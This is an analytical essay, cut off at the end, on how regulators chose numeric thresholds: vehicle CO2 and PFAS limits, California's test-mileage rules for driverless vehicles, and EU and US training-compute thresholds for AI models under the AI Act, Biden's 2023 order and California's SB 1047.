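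Carmakers and the United Auto Workers had asked for a slower start. The carmakers said they could not sell electric cars as fast as EPA assumed. The union worried about jobs at existing plants and held back its endorsement of President Biden until January 2024. EPA said it allowed the slower start because companies needed time to build factories and secure batteries, and drivers needed more chargers.

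Relief was large in the early years and faded toward the end, which is consistent with a lead-time problem. That does not show that 25 grams was the right amount of relief for 2029. EPA's proposal had also included an alternative with a more gradual path to a similar endpoint, so the agency may have expected from the start to end up there.

A slower start matters less the longer a rule lasts, because the final standard also applies to every later model year. But a slower start also delays the strictest years, and a new administration may take office before then. In February 2026, EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, along with its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health. EPA mainly argued that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate car emissions to address global climate change. That argument would apply to a standard of either 85 or 285 grams. States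 and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court.

### Averages and offsets

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each company's new cars. For 2025 to 2029, the average can be at most about 94 grams per kilometre (g/km), which is 15 percent below the 2021 baseline of about 110 g/km. The 2030 target is 55 percent below the baseline, or about 50 g/km. Companies that miss a target pay €95 per car sold for each g/km over it.

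By early 2025, electric cars were selling more slowly than carmakers had expected, and the industry warned of fines of about €15 billion. The Commission proposed letting companies meet the target on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of in each year. Parliament and the Council passed the change within about two months, leaving the target itself the same.

Averaging a limit over several years can loosen it for a company that already planned to cut its emissions. The company still has to make up for a year over the limit with lower emissions in another, but its existing plans may already do that. Suppose a carmaker planned to average 100 g/km in 2025, 94 in 2026 and 86 in 2027 to prepare for the much lower 2030 target. Under the old rule, it would have owed about €600 per car for 2025. Under the new rule, it owes nothing because its three-year average is 93.3, and it doesn't have to change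 its plans. Slow demand was a reasonable argument for some relief, since carmakers can't force people to buy electric cars, but companies whose emissions were already falling got most of that relief without having to do anything in return.

The change to the 2035 target is much larger. Existing law requires a 100 percent cut, which in effect bans new petrol and diesel cars. Padeanu compares the Commission's December 2025 proposal with a later deal between three party groups in Parliament in *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*. Parliament's environment committee adopted the deal's main target by 48 votes to 30 on November 4, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026).

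| Text | Cut in exhaust emissions by 2035 | Average allowed (g/km) | Offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 100% | 0 | None |
| Commission, December 2025 | 90% | 11 | Carmakers must offset the other 10% |
| Parliament's committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | 14 | Steel credits worth up to 7.5% |
| Plan reported in December 2026 | 90% | 11 | None required |

Under the Commission's proposal, officials could still say that carmakers would account for all of their emissions. Carmakers would cut exhaust emissions by 90 percent and offset the rest, mainly by using low-carbon steel made in the EU. But steel plants already come under the EU's cap on industrial emissions, so a cut at one plant can free up permits for another to emit more. Some of the offsets might therefore not reduce total emissions.

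New plans would drop even the duty to offset the last 10 percent, according to Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026), published on December 7. France and Germany had agreed in October to seek softer rules. Clean Energy Wire's *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (2026) quotes opponents who expect the deal to leave Europe behind in batteries. Euronews' *Seven EU countries push Brussels to stick to car emission rules* (2026) reports that seven other governments had urged the Commission in June to resist further weakening. Durán (2026), in *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita*, wrote that Parliament planned another vote in December. The 100 percent target remains the law until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

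Supporters of the softer target point to weak demand for electric cars. A forecast of demand could justify a lower target, but 87.5 percent looks more like a compromise than a forecast. The committee's steel credits also bring the total to a round 95 percent. Rewarding steel made in the EU has little to do with demand for electric cars, but it helps explain why the package won votes from politicians with steelworks to protect.

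### The same limit, two years later

In April 2024, EPA set its first national limits on PFAS in drinking water. It limited two of the chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, to 4 parts per trillion each, roughly the lowest level laboratories can reliably measure. Water systems had until 2029 to comply.

On May 18, 2026, EPA proposed to let water systems request two more years to meet its PFOA and PFOS limits. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) describes this as a way to "uphold" the limits. A separate proposal would remove the limits for three other PFAS and a rule on mixtures. EPA had not finalized either proposal as of November 21, according to *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026).

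EPA had a legal reason to move the date and leave the number alone. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires any revised limit to protect health at least as well as the old one, so raising the limit from 4 to 10 parts per trillion would have been hard to defend. But a delay also affects how much PFOA people drink. If a town's water contains 20 parts per trillion and the town takes the extra two years, its residents will drink as much PFOA in that time as they would in ten years at the limit of 4.

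Water utilities, some of which had sued over the 2024 rule, wanted more time. EPA justified the extension by pointing out that systems have to test their water, choose a treatment, find the money, hire workers, and build and test the equipment. This does take years. But the law normally gives systems three years to comply with a new limit, plus two more if they need to build something, and EPA had already given every system those two years when it set the 2029 deadline. To justify 2031, EPA would need to show that many systems could not finish in five years, and listing the steps does not establish that. The proposal does at least require systems to ask for the extra time, which fits EPA's reasoning better than an automatic delay for everyone.

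*EPA's Zeldin touts PFAS research ahead of 2029 water utility deadline* (Quinn, 2026) reports that EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, has also said companies are motivated to improve PFAS treatment, which could make compliance cheaper. Falling prices would be a reason to wait, but companies are probably investing partly because utilities have to buy the equipment by 2029, and a later deadline would weaken that incentive. A utility that still had not started building in 2031 could give the same reasons for another extension.

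## Where did California's test mileage for driverless vehicles come from?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote new rules for driverless vehicles between 2024 and 2026. It kept the number of test miles it had proposed but rewrote many of the related requirements, including what companies must report about those miles.

California has let companies test self-driving vehicles with a person at the wheel since 2014 and without one since 2018. Until the new rules, it excluded vehicles rated at more than 10,000 pounds, which ruled out all heavy trucks. A company now needs one permit to test with a driver in the seat who can take over at any moment, then a second to test without a driver, and then a third, called a deployment permit, to offer the vehicles to the public. Before getting each of the last two permits, it must complete at least 50,000 test miles with cars and other light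 vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy trucks. Up to 400,000 of the truck miles may come from other states.

### From X to 50,000

In late summer 2024, the California DMV published an informal draft, *Request for Informal Feedback on Proposed Draft Regulatory Language for Autonomous Vehicles*, that gave the minimum test mileage as "X number of miles." The DMV invited the public to suggest thresholds for both distance and time by October 14.

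The formal proposal came out on April 25, 2025, with 50,000 and 500,000 miles filled in. For the driverless testing permit, it dropped the draft's minimum period of testing and counted only miles. The DMV therefore chose its numbers in the six months before the formal proposal. Outsiders can usually see least at this stage, but here they can see more because the DMV treated the informal letters as public records.

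The speed-limit rule for driverless trucks also changed at the same stage. The 2024 draft would have limited driverless trucks to access roads and roads with a speed limit of at least 50 miles per hour. The proposal instead barred them from local roads with a limit of 25 or less, with some exceptions, which opened up most roads with limits between 25 and 50.

The DMV then took comments three times. The first round lasted 45 days and drew 80 written comments, and 30 people spoke at a hearing. The DMV then revised the text and took comments on it in two more rounds of about 15 days each, one in December 2025 and one in January and February 2026. Neither mileage figure changed.

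### The reasons the DMV gave

According to the *Initial Statement of Reasons*, in which the California DMV explained its proposed rule, the 50,000-mile minimum came from test data supplied by companies that already had driverless permits. The DMV based the 500,000-mile minimum for trucks on the mileage of fleets in other states, and added that trucks drive longer routes at higher speeds. It set a lower minimum of 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles, such as campus shuttles, because their routes are more limited.

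These explanations identify a kind of evidence but do not give enough detail to derive the numbers. The DMV did not list the earlier applicants' mileages or say whether 50,000 was the lowest, the average or a round number nearby. It also did not connect either figure to a crash rate. Its reason for requiring that 100,000 of the truck miles be driven in California is even less detailed. It considered that figure sufficient because of the trucks' size and speed.

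Basing a minimum on what successful applicants have already done is a sensible way to avoid an impossible requirement, but it doesn't show that what they did was enough. If earlier applicants had each driven 20,000 miles, the same method would have set the minimum at 20,000.

Differences in speed help justify requiring ten times as many test miles for trucks as for cars. A truck that averages 55 miles per hour on freeways covers 500,000 miles in about 9,100 hours, while a car that averages 15 in city traffic needs about 3,300 hours to cover 50,000. The truck requirement is therefore less than three times as large in hours, and the car probably meets more pedestrians and junctions in each hour.

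### Requests from both directions

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* summarizes comments on mileage from companies, most of which wanted a looser requirement. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, called the thresholds arbitrary and wanted the DMV to judge each case separately. Stack, another truck developer, objected that the thresholds burdened heavy vehicles most. Waabi wanted to count validated miles in simulation, and Aurora argued that a company's broader safety evidence was a better guide than mileage. Volvo's self-driving unit and Plus wanted credit for miles driven elsewhere in similar conditions.

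Knight-Swift, a large trucking company, asked for a higher threshold, arguing that 500,000 miles was too few to compare a driverless truck with one that has a driver. The company employs drivers and competes with other carriers, so it may have had commercial reasons for asking, but its statistical point was right.

The DMV gave Kodiak, Stack, Volvo and Waabi nearly the same answer, in places word for word, repeating where the numbers came from and saying it would not rely on them alone. Its answer to Waabi did not mention simulation. It told Knight-Swift that 500,000 miles was sufficient, again because of the miles fleets had driven in other states.

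Teamsters California, a union that represents truck drivers, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, also sent comments. Both have long wanted other requirements, for which a higher mileage minimum would have been a poor substitute. The Teamsters backed bills to require a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed versions in 2023 and 2024. Advocates has called for government performance tests, including a "vision test" for automated vehicles.

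The companies that stood to lose the most also had bigger complaints than mileage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, estimated that the proposal would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, mainly because of new reporting duties. The DMV's several-page summary of Waymo's comments includes no request to lower the mileage. A company that has already driven the miles has little reason to oppose a minimum that mostly affects newcomers. Truck developers could count miles they had driven in other states before the rules took effect, so some had to drive only the 100,000 miles required in California. Ten trucks each driving 500 miles a day would finish those in 20 days.

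### What did change

The provisions around the mileage figures moved a long way, nearly always in the direction companies had asked for.

| Provision | April 2025 proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Miles before driverless testing | 50,000 or 500,000 | Same |
| Miles before changing a driverless testing permit | 25,000 or 250,000 | Same, but only for listed changes |
| Reports when a test driver takes over | Every takeover | Only takeovers after a system failure |
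| Safety case | Completed, with supporting evidence | A description of the case and its evidence |
| Length of a testing permit | One year | Two years |
| Time to answer an urgent safety inquiry | 72 hours by default | A "reasonable time" |

A company that changes how or where its driverless vehicles operate has to test again with a driver in the seat. Companies worried that trivial changes would trigger this requirement. Waabi gave the example of adding trucks identical to the ones it already had. The DMV responded by requiring new test miles only for changes to the system's abilities or operating conditions, such as a new type of road or a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. Administrative changes, such as adding vehicles of an approved type, don't require new miles. The DMV may have intended this all along, since it had already described some changes as "basic updates" in 2025.

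California DMV contradicts itself about one part of the proposal, which treated a change in how police and firefighters interact with a vehicle as a permit change. In its list of amendments, the DMV says it removed this trigger because it could delay useful improvements. In the same document, it tells Waymo that it will not remove the trigger because such changes could affect public safety. A reader who relied only on the answers to comments would wrongly think the trigger was still in the text.

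During the revisions, the DMV removed the requirement that truck companies seeking an original deployment permit drive 100,000 miles in California. It later restored the requirement because it had not given the public proper notice of the removal, and said it might amend the provision in the future.

The change to takeover reports matters more for what we can learn from the test miles. Under the older rules, companies reported every disengagement, which is any time the automated system switched off or the test driver took control. The proposal would have made these reports monthly. Companies objected that drivers often take over for routine reasons, such as caution or the end of a shift, and that the counts misled the public. The DMV agreed and dropped the disengagement reports. Companies must now report a takeover only when the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stopped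 the system from driving reliably.

The companies' objection was sound, because a firm that tells its drivers to intervene early will have more disengagements than a reckless rival, and a regulator who ranked the two by that figure would rate the reckless one as safer. But the new definition gives companies more discretion over what to report. If a car misjudges a cyclist's speed and the test driver brakes, the software has still run as its designers intended, so one engineer might call this a system failure while another attributes the braking to the driver's caution. The DMV can ask for more information only about incidents it knows of.

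The DMV also loosened its safety case requirement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The proposal required a completed one covering part failures, whether the design copes when nothing has failed, machine learning risks, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. Companies would have had to submit a new version within ten business days of any material change. Under the final rule, they submit a "comprehensive description" that explains how the evidence supports the case, and they send updates only when they apply for a permit or the DMV asks.

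The DMV had practical reasons for asking for descriptions and summaries instead of the full evidence. The full evidence can be enormous and highly technical, and no single safety standard exists for automated driving. The DMV also said that it may hire outside experts to review what it receives. Waymo pointed out that descriptions and summaries are not what engineers mean by a safety case, and suggested calling them "core safety information documentation". The DMV kept the term "safety case".

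### What a clean record can show

If a vehicle has a given type of serious event at an average rate of r per mile, the chance that it has none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls below 5 percent once rn is greater than about 3, so n miles without an event rule out any rate above about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A truck fleet that drives 500,000 miles without an event probably has an event rate below one per 167,000 miles. For a car fleet that drives 50,000 miles without an event, the limit is one per 17,000 miles.

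Human drivers do far better than that on the outcomes people care about most. In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American research organization, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without an event to match the human record. The table uses the 2013 national rates they used.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Multiple of 500,000 | Multiple of 50,000 |
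|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 550 | 5,500 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 8 | 78 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 3 | 32 |

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, and that distance would be enough only if they had no fatal crashes. The RAND researchers calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone and would also need other methods.

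Trucks and cars have somewhat different death rates, and the national rate has changed a little since 2013, but both differences are small compared with a factor of 550. A driverless truck ten times as deadly as the average human driver would still complete 500,000 miles without killing anyone about 95 percent of the time. Doubling or halving the minimum would barely change what the DMV learned about deaths.

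The calculation also makes the test miles look like stronger evidence of safety than they are. It assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout testing, but developers update their software repeatedly. And in the miles that count toward the first driverless permit, a person in the driver's seat prevents some of the crashes, so a clean record is partly due to that person.

The miles are much more useful for measuring common problems. If a car's system fails five times in 50,000 miles, its true rate is probably between one failure per 4,000 miles and one per 31,000. The DMV could easily tell that car apart from one that fails every 1,000 miles, which would have about 50 failures. The change in reporting makes the mileage requirement less useful, because the distance stayed at 50,000 miles but companies now report fewer of the events that a regulator could measure over that distance.

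Waymo proposed a more direct comparison, in which experienced companies would report their rates of injuries, airbag deployments and police-reported crashes against those of human drivers, in place of some of the other reports. The DMV refused, partly because new and small companies could not produce enough crash data to be statistically meaningful. The table supports that reason, which also means that a company that has driven only the minimum test mileage has not driven far enough for anyone to tell whether its vehicles are safer than human drivers.

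### An experience requirement

The best defence of the 50,000- and 500,000-mile figures is that the DMV described them as enough experience to *apply* for a permit, never as proof of safety. It said it would judge each application as a whole, including the safety case and reports of crashes and hard braking. In its answer to Kodiak, the DMV explained that the miles give it road data to compare with the claims in the safety case. On this view, RAND's calculation doesn't undermine the figures, because it concerns the miles needed to prove safety.

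This is a reasonable account of what the numbers are for. California also requires drivers under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice, so that they meet a range of ordinary situations before the driving test. Nobody thinks those hours prove a teenager is safe. A minimum also saves officials from arguing with a company that wants to apply after 500 miles, though no calculation can determine exactly what the minimum should be.

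But the teenager then takes a driving test, whereas the DMV decided not to test the vehicles itself before issuing a permit. It also set no maximum number of failures. It rejected public suggestions of a hearing or suspension after three accidents, calling this a "rigid, event count threshold". A company with five system failures in 50,000 miles and a company with 50 over the same distance both meet the mileage requirement, and officials must decide how much the difference matters.

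The system therefore relies mostly on the safety case, which the DMV made less demanding while it kept the mileage fixed. How strict the system is depends on how hard officials and their outside experts press companies for the evidence behind the descriptions, which the mileage figure doesn't measure.

Counting only miles also makes the requirement easier to meet as fleets grow. Ten trucks driving 400 miles a day would take about four months to cover 500,000 miles, while 500 trucks would take two and a half days. The larger fleet might finish without encountering fog, a holiday weekend or a long stretch of roadworks. Companies would have to test throughout their intended operating conditions, which should prevent the most extreme cases, but the minimum testing period in the 2024 draft would have been a simpler way to do so.

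## How did the European Union arrive at its compute thresholds?

Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. This is the EU's best-known AI threshold, and negotiators changed it by a factor of ten in about nine days, mostly in private. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It chose that figure in 2025 after a public consultation, and the record of that decision is much fuller.

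### A law that began without a number

The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by what people used them for, and none of its provisions depended on compute. Software for screening job applicants, for example, was high-risk regardless of the size of the model behind it.

The Council and the Parliament both wanted to add rules for general-purpose AI. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note, describes how they differed. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose *systems* that might be used for high-risk purposes, with the Commission adjusting the details later. The Parliament voted in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous, and wanted to write duties for the developers of "foundation models" into the law. Neither position included a compute threshold.

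In the autumn of 2023, negotiators considered a tiered approach, with extra duties for the most capable models, and needed a way to identify those models. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper, opposed using compute or user numbers to identify them. Google argued that compute tracks capability only if the model's design, training algorithm and data stay the same, and developers keep improving all three. It preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, but conceded that they were "not commonly established". That made them hard to put into a law that negotiators hoped to finish within weeks.

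France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for these models and in November proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. By most accounts, France and Germany were partly protecting their own young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Shortly before a possible final trilogue on December 6, Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the three governments still did not support the approach of Spain, which was leading the negotiations for the Council. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate these developers as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the talks.

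### From 10^26 to 10^25

On November 28, Spain sent the other governments a compromise with two numeric thresholds. The law would presume that a model had "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that it had a significant effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. A developer whose model met either threshold would have to notify the Commission. President Biden had used 10^26 in an executive order four weeks earlier, which may be where Spain got the number.

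By December 7 the figure was 10^25. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) cites a leaked text seen by the news site Euractiv. In that text, the number of business users was no longer an automatic trigger, only one of the criteria officials could consider when designating a model individually. Negotiators reached their deal on December 8.

The change in the compute figure determined whether the threshold covered any known model at the time. By public estimates, OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, and Google about 5 × 10^25 for the largest version of Gemini. No known model had reached 10^26. But dropping the automatic user trigger loosened the rule for smaller, popular models. The November draft would have automatically covered a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and sold to 20,000 European companies, while the final law covers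 it only if the Commission designates it.

The public record does not show who asked for 10^25 or why. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, later hired outside experts to study the threshold. Their paper, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), says only that legislators "likely" chose it to capture the most advanced models of the time. A Euractiv editor published the 892-page negotiating table in January 2024, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, but the table does not help trace the number because the three institutions' original positions had no compute figure.

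A critic outside the talks cited a lower figure. The day after the deal, law professor Hacker (2023) wrote that even models trained with 10^24 FLOP posed safety and cybersecurity risks that the EU should not leave to self-regulation.

The timing, the round number and the missing explanation suggest bargaining. The Parliament wanted more regulation of these models than the three governments did, so it may have accepted fairly light duties in return for a lower threshold. The number could also have been based on evidence, since anyone who wanted the law to cover GPT-4 had to choose a threshold below 2 × 10^25, and 10^25 is the first power of ten below that. Like California's 50,000 miles, the threshold would then reflect what leading companies had already done, without showing that risk begins there.

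### What happens above 10^25

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, the Commission asks them, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Developers of open-source models also lose their exemption from some documentation duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

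Whether a model is covered can depend on which compute counts toward the total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run, 10^24 for fine-tuning (further training on selected data), and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. If the synthetic data is publicly accessible, the developer need not count the compute used to generate it, and the total falls to 9 × 10^24. The developer also need not count failed experiments, safety tests, or the training of a larger model whose outputs it used to train this one.

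Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, so a company could honestly report 9.5 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25. This margin matters only for models close to the threshold.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks, usually by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The main evidence is actual or forecast benchmark results, so performance tests, which Google wanted as the trigger, serve as a defence instead. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards those safeguards as part of what the law requires. The developer has to meet all its duties while it waits for a decision.

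A rebuttal depends on whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission has said it does not treat this as a fixed level, and it also considers how far a model is above 10^25. As the leading models improve, a developer whose model is slightly over the threshold should therefore find it easier to get an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

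### From 10^22 to 10^23

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no number. Under an explanatory recital, models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) should count if they were trained on "a large amount of data", a phrase the recital does not define.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, wanted a test that small companies could easily apply. In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) suggested 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images. Compute combines the size of a model with the amount of training data, through a formula that works for most large language models:

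training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Each time a model processes one during training, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9), or about 17 trillion, tokens. The table shows how many trillions of tokens models of different sizes need to reach each threshold.

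| Parameters | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.7 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 7 billion | 0.24 | 2.4 | 240 |
| 70 billion | 0.024 | 0.24 | 24 |

The final guidelines, published in July 2025, raised the figure to 10^23. The Commission explained in a footnote that several of the models it had used as examples in April came from universities or research non-profits, which had trained them only for research, so they did not represent the models the law should cover. It replaced them with commercial models.

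| | April 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Example models | 4 | 8 |
| Lowest and highest compute | 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 |
| Median | About 5 × 10^22 | About 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Threshold | 10^22 | 10^23 |
| Outputs covered | Text or images | Text, speech, and images or video made from text |

The public record lets readers check this reasoning, but not the reasoning behind 10^25. Most of the language models added in July had one to three billion parameters and were trained on 10 to 36 trillion tokens, so 17 trillion was a fair description of current practice. But the median rose only about threefold while the threshold rose tenfold, because the Commission considered only powers of ten. Either 3 × 10^22 or 5 × 10^22 would have fitted the April examples better than 10^22 did.

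The footnote also gives a reason based on who should be covered rather than what the models can do, since a model is no less general when a university trains it. In effect, the Commission raised what counts as "a large amount of data" for a billion-parameter model from about 2 trillion tokens to 17 trillion.

### Which models the change released

The higher threshold excluded mostly small language models. Two of the April examples fall between the old and new thresholds: a research model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The larger one stayed on the July list as an example of a widely used model, even though it is below the threshold that the list supports. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a widely used 2023 model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, also falls between the two thresholds,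 at about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

Developers of such models no longer have to assume that they must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission can still treat a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. A narrow model above the threshold, such as one that only transcribes speech, does not count as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of at least 201 models at the 10^23 level and another 126 that might reach it.

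### What respondents wanted

The consultation lasted a month, and several respondents objected more to the use of compute as a measure than to the number. AFME, a trade association for banks and other financial firms, accepted 10^22 for the time being in its *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the General-purpose AI Rules* (2025), but wanted officials to also consider the range of tasks a model can perform. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, rejected 10^22 and argued that compute was hard to determine and gave developers a way to avoid regulation. The software industry group BSA (2025) called for a more flexible, risk-based approach.

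The Commission kept compute as its measure and did not attribute the higher number to any comment. It also took advice from the Joint Research Centre's outside experts and showed an earlier version to national governments on June 30. The commenters, the experts or the governments could have prompted the change. The experts' published work went further than the guidelines. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring a model's generality with capability tests, while the Commission said only that it might consider benchmarks in the future.

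Comments probably had more influence on the rules for companies that modify someone else's model. In April the AI Office suggested that a company would take on a developer's duties if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the proposed threshold, to modify a general-purpose model. AFME objected that ordinary fine-tuning should not count, and BSA wanted to cover only changes that significantly increased a model's core capabilities and risks. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the final guidelines set the line at a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a company can now use up to 10^24 without taking on those duties, more than 300 times the April figure. This loosened the rules far more than the change from 10^22 to 10^23 did, and in the direction the industry had asked for.

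The Commission also softened the legal status of the 10^23 figure. The April paper called the threshold a presumption, while the July guidelines call it an "indicative criterion", according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

### Attempts to change either number

The Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block. Spain's November 2023 draft would have used implementing acts instead, which give national officials a vote, as they had in the decision on the diesel road test. Spain had warned the other governments that it might have to give way to the Parliament on some of these powers.

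Erben and colleagues thought the 10^25 threshold covered too many older models, and advised raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. The Joint Research Centre published their study with a notice that it did not represent the Commission's position. Some in the industry also asked for 10^26. The Commission had not used its power to change the threshold when it issued the guidelines, and there is no public sign that it has done so since.

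Legislators had another chance to change the 10^25 threshold in May 2026, when the Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments to the AI Act that postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the deal, lists new bans, new deadlines and new powers for the AI Office, but no change to the threshold. The 10^23 figure appears only in the guidelines, so the amendments could not have changed it directly. The Commission can revise it without anyone's consent and has promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market develop.

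## How did American compute thresholds change between bill and law?

The main American compute threshold has stayed at 10^26 FLOP since 2023, through a presidential order, a proposed federal rule, and laws in California and New York. Lawmakers added tests based on a model's cost or its developer's revenue, and they cut the fines. The EU's main compute threshold, by contrast, fell by a factor of ten during the final negotiations.

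### The 2023 order and the Commerce proposal

On October 30, 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require companies to report on their most powerful models, including their training plans, security, and safety test results. The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). Both figures applied only until Commerce set its own. The section that contains them gives no reason for either.

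A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce agency that drafted the reporting rule, gave a partial reason for the threshold. It wrote that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and that small organizations rarely have that much computing power. This explains who would not have to report, but not why risk would begin at that level. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

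It proposed no change to 10^26 but revised the definition of a reportable cluster, a group of linked machines that can train AI.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposal, September 2024 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" | Probably looser |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 | Looser |
| Location | A single data center | Anywhere | Stricter |

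Sparsity lets chips skip multiplications by zero, and chipmakers often advertise the higher speed it allows. If a chip runs twice as fast with sparsity, a company that counts without it can own twice as many chips before it has to report. Dropping the location condition would have covered companies that link several data centers for one training run. The bureau did not explain these changes. It also left the lower threshold for biological models to a separate survey, and neither California bill discussed below adopted it.

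The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to compute thresholds. Commerce had not finalized the rule by mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the rule never took effect.

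### SB 1047: a cost test and a veto

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols, include a way to shut down their models, and assess the models' dangers before release. The law firm Foley (2024) noted that the bill's 10^26 threshold mirrored the one in Biden's executive order.

The first version of SB 1047 also covered models that used less compute but were likely to be as capable as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. In June, Wiener dropped that alternative and added a requirement that the training compute also cost more than $100 million at market prices. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a LessWrong post, called this a "big change that severely weakens" the bill.

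Requiring a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold weakened the bill. At a price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, so the two thresholds coincide. If the price falls to 25 cents, the same run costs $25 million, and a developer can use up to 4 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applies. The written compute threshold would have stayed the same while the effective one rose as chips became cheaper. The bill would also have raised the dollar figure with inflation every year.

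In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), warned that lawmakers might have to amend the $100 million cost test if models trained with 10^26 operations became both cheap and dangerous. The committee gave a new state body the power to change the compute thresholds from 2027, but not the cost threshold.

None of the letter writers quoted in that analysis asked for a cost test. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, complained about the effect on startups, and the bill's supporters used the $100 million figure to answer such complaints. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on a site supporting the bill, the bill would affect only an "extremely small set" of developers. The test was probably meant to reassure startups and their investors, but the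 analysis doesn't record who proposed it.

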